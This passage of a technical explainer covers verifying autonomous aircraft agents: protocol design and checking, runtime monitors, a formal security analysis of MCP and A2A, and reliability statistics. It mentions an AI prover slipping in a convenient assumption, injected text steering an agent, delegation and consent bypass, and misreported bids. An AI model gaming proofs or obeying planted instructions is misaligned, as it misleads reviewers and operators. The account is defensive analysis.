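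Kiran Gopinathan later tested the verified library with a very large number of generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean software that runs the program, and a way to crash a part of the library that the proofs did not cover. Proofs written by people also leave room for such bugs. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, and traced them to errors in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the proved parts.

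AI can write the verification tools as well. A tool called vibecheck, which its developers created over two months using mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, took second place in VNN-COMP 2026. Anyone can confirm a counterexample it finds by running the network on that input, but when it reports that a property holds, users have to rely on the tool, which requires more trust than a Lean proof. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so they may not discover that a property was falsely reported to hold unless another tool finds a counterexample.

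Making proofs easier to write would remove a real bottleneck for software such as a compression library, where "return the original data" covers most of what users want. No requirement for an autonomous aircraft is both that short and that complete. If writing proofs took 80% of the work of verifying the aircraft's agent, and specifying requirements and validating models took the other 20%, eliminating the proof-writing would make verification at most five times faster. The remaining work would still be open to the kind of modelling error that overstated the separation between Webster's aircraft by 309 feet.

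AI can also suggest missing requirements and search for unrealistic assumptions. But a proof assistant will accept a valid proof even if the requirement is the wrong one. An AI system that has trouble proving a theorem might also add an assumption that makes the proof easy, such as that no aircraft approaches faster than 10 metres per second. A reviewer can let the proof assistant check the proof, but must still read the theorem and its assumptions. Somebody also has to fly a helicopter towards the camera to measure the distance at which the detector reports it.

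## How are interactions between agents specified and checked?

Every aircraft heading for the pad, including the delivery aircraft, needs a slot from the landing-site service before it can land. Even if engineers prove that each aircraft's program and the landing-site service meet their own specifications, two aircraft could still descend to the same pad, because messages take time to arrive and can cross on the way. To prevent this, engineers also have to specify the exchange between the programs with an interaction protocol, which sets out which messages agents may exchange, in what order and with what meaning.

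### Two aircraft with one slot

Suppose the protocol has four messages. The aircraft sends a request, the service answers with an offer of a particular slot, and the aircraft sends accept. If the service gets no answer within 20 seconds, it may send cancel and offer the slot to another aircraft, so that an unresponsive aircraft cannot block the pad.

The aircraft's programmers decide that an accepted slot belongs to the aircraft, which can therefore ignore a later cancel message as out of date. This looks sensible, as does the service programmers' decision that a cancelled offer is no longer valid, which lets the service ignore a later accept message.

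| Time | Event | Who believes it holds the slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The service offers the 14:10 slot to aircraft 1 | Nobody |
| 19 s | Aircraft 1 sends accept, but the network is slow | Aircraft 1 |
| 20 s | The service sends cancel to aircraft 1 and offers the slot to aircraft 2 | Aircraft 1 |
| 21 s | Accept and cancel arrive, and both receivers ignore them | Aircraft 1 |
| 25 s | Aircraft 2 sends accept | Aircraft 1 and aircraft 2 |

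Every program has followed its rules. Aircraft 1 accepted an offer that was open as far as it could tell, and the service never had two open offers for one slot. They have broken a safety property that appears in neither program's specification:

□¬(B₁ *slot* ∧ B₂ *slot*)

That is, the two aircraft never both believe they hold the slot. In terms of contracts, aircraft 1 assumed that an accepted offer stands, but the service never guaranteed this.

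The engineers can repair the protocol by letting only the service decide who holds a slot. They add a fifth message, confirm, and four rules:

1. An aircraft holds a slot only after it receives a confirm. The service keeps a record with at most one holder per slot, and enters the aircraft there before sending the confirm.
2. The service may not cancel a slot that it has confirmed. Only the aircraft can give it up, and it stops believing that it holds the slot before it sends its own cancel.
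3. The service clears the entry only when that cancel arrives.
4. Every offer has a new number, and an aircraft ignores a confirm for an offer that it has already given up.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. In this case, the invariant is that whenever an aircraft believes it holds the slot, the service's record names that aircraft. Rule 1 makes this true when the belief begins, and rules 2 and 3 keep it true until the belief ends. Rule 4 covers the case in which the aircraft's cancel crosses the service's confirm. Since the record never names more than one aircraft, no two aircraft can hold the slot at once.

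With this repair, the pad stays blocked if an aircraft's radio fails after the confirm, because no cancel arrives. The engineers could let every slot expire at a fixed time, but then the aircraft and the service would need synchronized clocks.

### Three ways to write a protocol

Researchers have designed languages for communication between agents since the early 1990s. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) begins its history with KQML, in which every message has a type such as "ask" or "tell". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) followed with a similar message language and a small set of standard protocols, drawn as diagrams that show the order of messages.

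Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) object in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* that these diagrams have no formal semantics, so no tool can verify them. They also object that FIPA defines a message's meaning by the agents' beliefs and intentions. The landing-site service cannot inspect the beliefs of another company's aircraft. Chopra and colleagues prefer to define a message by the commitments it creates. An accept message might commit the aircraft to leaving the pad within three minutes of landing, which the service can check with a camera.

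Trace expressions make the message-order approach precise. A trace is a sequence of events, and an expression stands for the set of traces that the protocol allows. The main operators are "·" (then), "∨" (or), "∧" (both constraints apply) and "|" (in any interleaved order). The original landing-slot protocol, for one aircraft, is

*request* · *offer* · (*accept* ∨ *cancel*)

A trace expression can also refer to itself, so it can describe protocols that repeat forever. It can require two kinds of event to occur the same number of times, which a finite-state machine cannot do.

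Information protocols leave out message order altogether. In the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), the designer lists what the sender of each message must already know and what new information the message creates. The landing-slot protocol might look like this:

| Message | Sender | Must already know | Creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Aircraft | Nothing | Request number |
| Offer | Service | Request number | Slot |
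| Accept | Aircraft | Request number, slot | Outcome |
| Cancel | Service | Request number, slot | Outcome |

The service needs the request number to make an offer, so the request has to come first. The request number is a key that identifies one run of the protocol, and each item may have only one value within a run. The table therefore shows the race, because two agents can each create the outcome without knowing about the other. In the repaired version, accept creates a "reply", and only the service creates the outcome, by sending either confirm or cancel.

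But this rule applies to each request number separately, and requests from two aircraft have different numbers, so a service with a programming mistake could still confirm the same slot to both. The record with one holder per slot is part of the service's own program, and engineers have to verify it there.

*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2020) compared BSPL with four languages based on message order, two of which use trace expressions. In one of the four, a seller could answer a request for figs with an offer of jam, because the language checks only that both are pieces of text. None of the four could handle a purchase in which payment and delivery may cross. The comparison is not neutral, since Singh designed BSPL and the criteria reward its strengths, but the examples are small enough for readers to check.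 The same researchers acknowledge in their later paper that designers using BSPL have to invent items like "outcome" just to keep two messages apart.

### Can each agent follow the rule from what it sees?

A trace expression describes an exchange as if somebody could watch all of it. A real agent sees only the messages that it sends and receives. A protocol is enactable if agents in that position can still follow it. Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues (2019), in *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols*, define this by taking each agent's part of the protocol, running all the parts together without any extra messages, and comparing the results:

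traces(*all the parts together*) = traces(*the whole protocol*)

If the parts produce only some of the permitted traces, the protocol is weakly enactable. The agents never break it, but they have less freedom than the designer intended.

How an interaction is specified and checked depends on what "before" means. In the paper's example, Alice cancels one holiday flat before booking another, but the booking platform still charges her because the second owner received the booking before the first received the cancellation. The delivery aircraft would have the same problem if it switched from landing site 1 to landing site 2 and its operator allowed only one booking at a time.

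| Meaning of "cancel before booking" | When the agents can ensure it |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sends the cancellation before it sends the booking | On any network |
| The aircraft sends the cancellation before site 2 receives the booking | On any network |
| Site 1 receives the cancellation before site 2 receives the booking | Only if the network delivers each sender's messages in order, even to different receivers |
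| Site 1 receives the cancellation before the aircraft sends the booking | Only if every message arrives before anyone sends another |

An ordinary internet connection preserves order only between one sender and one receiver, so it does not guarantee the third meaning. The engineers could require site 1 to acknowledge the cancellation before the aircraft can book, but this is a different protocol with an extra message.

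Ferrando and colleagues also tested a protocol in which either the first agent messages the second or the second messages the first. Under every meaning of "before", the protocol was enactable only if each message arrived before anyone sent another, because otherwise both agents can choose at the same time. The choice between accept and cancel in the landing-slot protocol has this form, so engineers could have rejected the design before anyone programmed it.

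### Checking every order of messages

A tool called Tango checks information protocols for safety and liveness, which have narrower meanings here than in temporal logic. A protocol is safe if no run can give an item two values, and live if every run can still reach completion.

Chopra and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a protocol called Flexible Purchase. A buyer requests an item. The buyer may then pay at any time, and the seller may ship the item at any time after learning of the request. These three messages involve six events, a send and a receive for each. The events can occur in 12 complete orders, called maximal paths in the tool.

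Tango reduced the 12 paths to one because many differences in order don't affect the result. For example, whether the payment arrives just before or just after the seller ships, both messages remain possible and both agents end up with the same information. Tango took about a millisecond per check to find the protocol safe and live. Listing all the paths took only about six milliseconds, so the saving hardly matters here, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with protocol size.

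The researchers then introduced a mistake by changing the shipment message so that it created the item "paid", which the payment message also creates. Tango reported that the protocol was unsafe and gave a path in which the buyer pays while the seller ships. It also reported that the protocol was not live, because no message now created the "status" item that a complete run needs. The race between accept and cancel would produce the same kind of safety report.

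A live protocol can still stall because an agent may choose not to send a message or the network may lose one, and the receiver cannot tell which has happened. The same researchers therefore let programmers add reminders. For example, a seller can repeat the shipping notice every day until the payment arrives or the seller has sent five reminders. Repeating a message does no harm in BSPL, because a duplicate contains nothing new. The landing-site service could also use reminders, though a hovering aircraft would need them every few seconds.

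### Watching the messages

Runtime verification also works on messages between agents from different companies, and a trace expression can serve directly as the monitor. After each event, the monitor replaces the expression with one describing what the protocol still allows. After a request and an offer, the landing-slot expression becomes *accept* ∨ *cancel*, and after an accept, the protocol allows no further messages.

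In the race, a monitor that sees messages as the agents send them would therefore raise an alarm at 20 seconds, when the service sends its cancel. Aircraft 2 accepts five seconds later, which might be enough time to withdraw the second offer. But it would be wrong to blame the service, which could not have known about the accept. Engineers should check that a protocol is enactable before they use it to judge an agent's behavior.

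In *RV4JaCa*, Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. It collects every message between the agents and compares it with rules written in a language based on trace expressions. If an agent breaks a rule, a separate monitoring agent can warn the agents involved. Under one rule, a human user who has asked the system to validate a plan should not change the subject before the system has finished.

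Monitors can miss messages too. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) handles this by adding probabilities. In its example, mission control sends a Mars rover one message every half hour. While the rover is autonomous, the message is a routine "ping" 90% of the time, and otherwise an order to go at maximum speed (5%), stop (3%) or go slowly (2%). If the monitor misses this message, it keeps all four possibilities with those weights. Suppose the next message is "keep", an order to stay in the current mode. Control never sends this to an autonomous rover, so the missing message cannot have been a ping.

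### When anyone may join

Engineers do not know in advance how many aircraft will use a busy landing site, so they would like to prove that no two aircraft ever hold the same slot, however many there are. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that this kind of problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

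No tool can verify every group of agents when group size is unlimited, because unlimited agents can act as unlimited memory. If each agent stores one unit of a count, a large enough group can carry out any computation. A tool that could verify every such group could also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no algorithm can do that.

Engineers can still get answers for restricted systems. The 2013 paper gives a procedure for one class of systems that finds a cutoff, a number of agents large enough to represent all larger groups. If the cutoff for the landing site were three, a model checker would only have to examine systems of up to three aircraft. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also allows any number of agents, but covers only safety properties.

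A third option is to limit how many agents are present at once. *Verification of Data-aware Business Processes in the Presence of Ontologies* (2016) describes research on open multi-agent systems, in which agents come and go while the system runs. Verification became decidable when the researchers limited the agents and data present at any moment. A landing site that admits at most 20 aircraft at a time could therefore be easier to verify, and its operator could make that limit a condition of use.

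Even with a fixed number of agents, a property can be hard to check if it concerns what the agents could achieve by strategy. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains that this problem is undecidable when agents have incomplete information but remember everything they have seen. It proposes using runtime verification to gather evidence that model checking cannot provide.

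### The protocols that language-model agents use

A language-model agent on the delivery aircraft would probably use two newer protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a weather service. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes what it can do (*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, 2026). The agents then exchange messages about a task until it succeeds, fails or is cancelled. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A.

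These protocols standardise the format of messages more than their content. Neither has a rule about double-booked landing slots, for instance. The messages also contain ordinary language, which a language model may treat as an instruction even when it comes from an untrusted source.

In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, published a formal analysis of MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols. They extracted the rules from each protocol's documents, including 37 for MCP, and turned them into models in the specification language TLA+. A model checker then tested the models against 11 security principles. One principle is that an agent may not pass on more authority than it was originally given:

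*delegated*(*A*, *B*) ⊆ *original*(*A*)

The models included an attacker who could insert instructions into text, exaggerate an agent's abilities or misuse delegation. Across the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, the researchers found 33 violations in the specifications. They also modelled five ways of joining protocols through shared software, such as a program that passes the results of an MCP tool to an A2A agent. Of the 21 properties that should still have held after the protocols were joined, 20 failed.

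The paper was preliminary, and a larger team revised the analysis in June. The main figures changed as follows:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-level findings, out of 55 combinations | 33 | 35 |
| Tests on real software | 42 | 80 |
| Models of joined protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Failed properties of joined protocols | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

The failure rate for joined protocols fell from 95% to 70%, but the June set includes 12 new kinds of check on whether the connecting software stays within its permissions. Because the two rates cover different checks, the drop does not show that the protocols improved.

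Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, also changed their assessment of a protocol called ANP. The March paper called it the least mature of the five protocols, with a vague white paper as its specification. The June paper credited it with the strongest built-in security mechanisms in the study. Either ANP's documents had changed a great deal or the first reading of them was poor. In both cases, the exact counts deserve less weight than the types of flaw that both papers found.

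| Type of flaw | What can go wrong | Possible effect on the delivery aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Text gains authority | Outside text steers a later action | A line in a weather notice leads the agent to give up its slot |
| Delegation grows | An agent passes on more authority than it received | A helper that may only request slots can also cancel them |
| Consent gets lost | An action avoids an approval step by going through another protocol | The person at the depot never gets to approve a diversion |
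| Access lasts too long | Credentials still work after a session ends | A former contractor can read flight plans |
| Records have gaps | No log covers the step between two protocols | Investigators cannot tell why the aircraft changed pads |

Most of these findings are not breaches of the protocols' own rules. MCP's specification does require servers to clean up tool output, and the researchers found that the official software did not, which they classify as non-compliance. A2A sets no limit on delegation, so an agent that passes on too much authority still complies with it, and the researchers classify this as a gap in the design. Someone who disagrees with their 11 principles could reject the A2A finding but not the MCP one.

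The analysis also covered only small models, with runs of at most 12 operations. Any failure it found can happen in the model, but a pass proves nothing about larger systems. The analysis shows what could happen if a language model followed a planted instruction, but not how often one would. The researchers tested only two of the eight combinations on real software, and neither was MCP with A2A.

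The most awkward finding for a certifier is that responsibility for security is often unassigned or unenforced. In June the team examined who was supposed to provide each security control and whether the software enforced it. Beyond basic message handling, only the identity check in ANP was both assigned and enforced. None of the protocols assigned responsibility for what happens when it is connected to another. If the delivery aircraft used MCP for its weather reports and A2A for its landing slots, its manufacturer would have to accept responsibility for the connection, since nobody else has, and would have no standard method for verifying it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no general framework for verifying systems of such agents part by part.

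### Valid messages and honest bids

Even a perfect protocol checker would accept a false statement if it was in the right format. Albayaydh and Zhao studied this problem by having language-model agents negotiate using messages designed for the A2A protocol. A program between the agents checked that each message followed the rules, such as making an offer in the right turn, and sent back any that didn't.

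In one task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as highly as the other, and they preferred different goods. The best deal gave each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400, compared with 300 for an even split. The researchers ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two models. With a fixed message format, every negotiation ended in agreement. Adding the checker made the results more consistent but barely changed the average value, so agents exchanging valid messages still missed about a fifth of what was possible. The average rose from 75.8% to 78.2% of the maximum with one model and fell from 83.5% to 82.8% with the other.

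The other main task was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid one's true value, because the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price. One bidder valued the item at 90 and the others at 65 and 40. With each model, the bidder who valued the item at 90 won all 30 auctions. That bidder bid exactly 90 every time with one model but only once with the other, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

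A regulator who looked only at the winners would see no difference between the two models. The difference would matter if a rival valued the item at 80, because a bidder who valued it at 90 but bid 75 would then lose. A message checker would not catch the low bid, since 75 and 90 are both valid numbers. Both models were small and came through the same provider, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current models. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves. They succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, which the researchers attributed partly to a flaw in their set-up.

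An inaccurate bid may be a mistake, but agents can also use valid messages in bad faith. An operator could have its aircraft always reserve three slots and cancel two at the last minute. The landing-site service could detect this by counting cancellations over many flights, and could charge for them. An aircraft that falsely reported a low battery to land first would be harder to catch. The service could request the battery reading, but that would also come from the aircraft, so the operators would have to agree to let someone inspect the battery after landing.

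## How much can testing and operating experience show?

A proof about the delivery aircraft's agent doesn't cover a dirty lens or a weak motor. Flying the whole aircraft tests all its parts together, including the ones nobody thought to model. The difficulty is how much flying is needed, as a short calculation shows.

### Three divided by the hours

Count it as a failure whenever the aircraft comes within 150 metres of another. If failures happen at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is

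*e*^(−*λn*)

Suppose the engineers fly *n* hours and have no failures. They can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%, the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies *e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, which gives

*λ* = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | Twelve aircraft flying eight hours a day |
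|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 10 months |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 86 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 86,000 years |

A depot could therefore demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours within a year if no failures occurred. A single failure would raise the required operating time from 30,000 hours to about 47,400.

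The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being better than the limit, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Twelve aircraft with the same software, flying through the same fog for an hour, may all miss the same helicopter, so their twelve hours provide less evidence than twelve hours flown separately. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown to the model, the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another.

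The test flights must also resemble the real ones. Thirty thousand hours over empty farmland provide little evidence of how an aircraft will perform over a city with a hospital helipad. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Finally, the aircraft, including its software, must stay the same throughout the test, and commercial software rarely does.

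### Why nobody can test down to one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 airliners meeting aviation's strictest target, one failure per billion hours, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The target is therefore not absurdly strict, but they argued in 1993 that no available method could show that complex software met it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA. Both papers examined the obvious ways around the problem.

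One way to estimate a program's reliability is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second, because the remaining bugs would so rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

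Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, and programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones.

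Their programs were fairly unreliable, and Butler and Finelli explain why an experiment cannot confirm that better ones fail more independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. That is about 300 times as often as we would expect if they failed independently, yet two versions would probably never fail together during a test lasting a century. The delivery aircraft's engineers would face this problem if they multiplied a camera's miss rate by a radar's to get a very small combined miss rate.

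These arguments limit what people can establish before software enters service, but the software may be better than they can show. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year. The evidence came from operating many exchanges that customers already depended on.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system's safety before they test it. If they have verified a simple fallback controller on the delivery aircraft, for example, they have some reason to expect the aircraft to be safe. Bayesian statistics combines this expectation, called a prior, with the test results. But it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and when tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

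Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 hours". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

In the version by Zhao and colleagues, let *θ* be the prior confidence that the system meets an engineering goal *ε*, and let *p* be the less demanding rate that the assessor needs to demonstrate. After *n* failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

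*C* = *θe*^(−*εn*) / [*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*pn*)].

In the worst case, a bad system's failure rate is just above *p*, which gives it the best chance of passing the test by luck. For the delivery aircraft, let *ε* be one failure per 100,000 hours and *p* one per 10,000. An assessor who starts 80% confident that the rate is at most *ε* needs about 17,300 hours without failure to become 95% confident that it is at most *p*. Starting at 90% reduces this to 8,300 hours, while starting at 50% raises it to 32,700, slightly more than the simple bound requires.

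The result thus depends heavily on the prior, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved to be free of safety faults. This is reasonable for a simple safety monitor but not for a new kind of neural network. The method also leaves the strictest target impractical to demonstrate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a system meets a goal of one failure in ten billion hours would still need some 830 million hours of operation to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion.

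Engineers can also count surrogates, which are events more common than the accident they care about. The delivery aircraft might come within 300 metres of another aircraft a hundred times for every time it comes within 150. But a software change could halve the number of encounters within 300 metres without affecting the number within 150, if the closest ones involve helicopters that the camera does not detect. Developers of self-driving cars have long counted disengagements, in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but not for safety claims. A company could improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before intervening.

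The records need enough detail too. If a log records only that the detector made a mistake, analysts can't tell whether it missed a helicopter or reported one that was not there. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even deliberately cautious use of such records can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Some mistakes are also hard to identify afterwards. If the aircraft turns away and nothing happens, analysts have to work out what would have happened if it had flown on.

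### Scenarios and simulators

Most flying is uneventful, so engineers concentrate on testing the eventful parts. In scenario-based testing, they describe a type of encounter by a few quantities, such as closing speed, height, visibility and the angle of the sun, and run many combinations in simulation and fewer in real flights. They can choose difficult combinations to find faults, or sample combinations in proportion to how often they occur in service to estimate a failure rate. Results from difficult combinations alone do not give a failure rate, because they do not account for how often those combinations occur.

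Importance sampling gets an estimate from difficult scenarios by correcting for their frequency. Suppose a helicopter approaches out of a low sun on one delivery flight in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated flights, the engineers would probably never see it. They instead give 5,000 of the flights this encounter, and the aircraft fails in 100 of them, or 2%. The encounter therefore causes failures on about

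0.02 × 1/100,000 = 1 flight in 5 million.

Ordinary sampling would need around 500 million simulated flights to produce the same 100 failures. Other techniques search automatically for the conditions most likely to cause a failure. All of these methods depend on correct assumptions about how often hazardous conditions occur. If low-sun encounters are ten times as common as the engineers think, so are the failures. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that nobody put into the simulator.

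The simulator also has to behave like the real world. Engineers can check this by flying a set of encounters with the real aircraft, reproducing each one in simulation and comparing the results. They need to compare how often poor results occur as well as the averages. A simulator might predict the detector's average range almost perfectly, but have it fall below 1,200 metres in 2% of encounters when the real figure is 9%. The comparison should include the edges of the operational design domain and some flights that the developers did not use to tune the simulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the draft guidance on the UN rules for driverless vehicles sets out a framework for judging a simulation's credibility and says virtual tests should stay within what the simulation tools can handle.

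The 3/*n* rule also limits how well engineers can check the simulator, especially on rare events, where they need it most. If they compare 300 real encounters with their simulations and find no real failure that the simulator missed, it could still miss a failure in up to 1% of encounters. A simulated failure rate of one in a million therefore needs other support, such as separate tests of the camera model and the flight physics.

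### What 271 million driverless miles show

Large fleets collect experience much faster than a single depot. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet's death rate was 20% lower would take billions of miles.

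Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the lower figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas, regardless of fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo vehicles involved | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Waymo's rate per million miles, with 95% interval | Human rate per million miles |
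|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals from the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses. The intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human figures. Even so, the human rates are so far outside the intervals that chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

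The results for single cities need more care. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, a 100% reduction in each. In Los Angeles, with 67.1 million miles driven, the upper limit is 0.045 per million, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the absence of such crashes there does not yet show an improvement. In Austin, the limit is 0.14, below the human rate of 0.17, but a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7, would just include the human rate.

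The mileage is too low to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would be very weak evidence of an improvement. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical result, and it does not report deaths separately. It relies partly on scenarios instead. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations cover crashes that human drivers had, and a driverless car might have different ones.

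An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) largely supports the company's broader findings. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate, based on 64 crashes, is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

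The disputes are mostly about what to compare:

- **Reporting.** Around half of all human crashes never reach the police, while driverless operators had to report even a scraped undercarriage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes serious enough to include. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction its 82% reduction would be about 74%.
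- **Location.** IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.
- **Passengers.** Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has fewer people in it to injure. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by as much.
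- **Drivers.** The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They show whether the cars improve on current traffic, but the UN rules require performance at least as good as a competent driver's. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly.

The figures also leave out motorways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison, and the cities get almost no snow. They don't cover other companies' cars, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. That method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

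IIHS's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data system could not track a large expansion. Researchers had to read and classify the crash reports by hand, and Teoh and colleagues say this is unsustainable as the fleets grow.

### When the software changes

Strictly speaking, each software update starts a new test. If the delivery company updates its twelve aircraft every month, each version flies about 2,900 hours, and even a month without failures can't demonstrate a rate lower than about one failure per 960 hours. A decade of clean monthly records would show that the company's versions had been safe on average, but the next one might contain a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

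Waymo's crash figures combine all its software releases, as studies of car safety features usually do. The company says that it uses its safety case, not these figures, to decide whether a new release is safe enough. Crash figures could hardly support that decision, because human drivers would average less than one serious-injury crash in four million miles, so the absence of such crashes over that distance is very little evidence that a release is safe.

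Restarting the count of clean hours after a failure can be too lenient. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the delivery aircraft fails after 5,000 hours, a fresh start requires 30,000 clean hours to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, while counting the failure requires another 42,400 clean hours. With the simple bound, a fresh start is stricter if the failure comes later than about 17,400 hours, so a careful assessor would calculate both.

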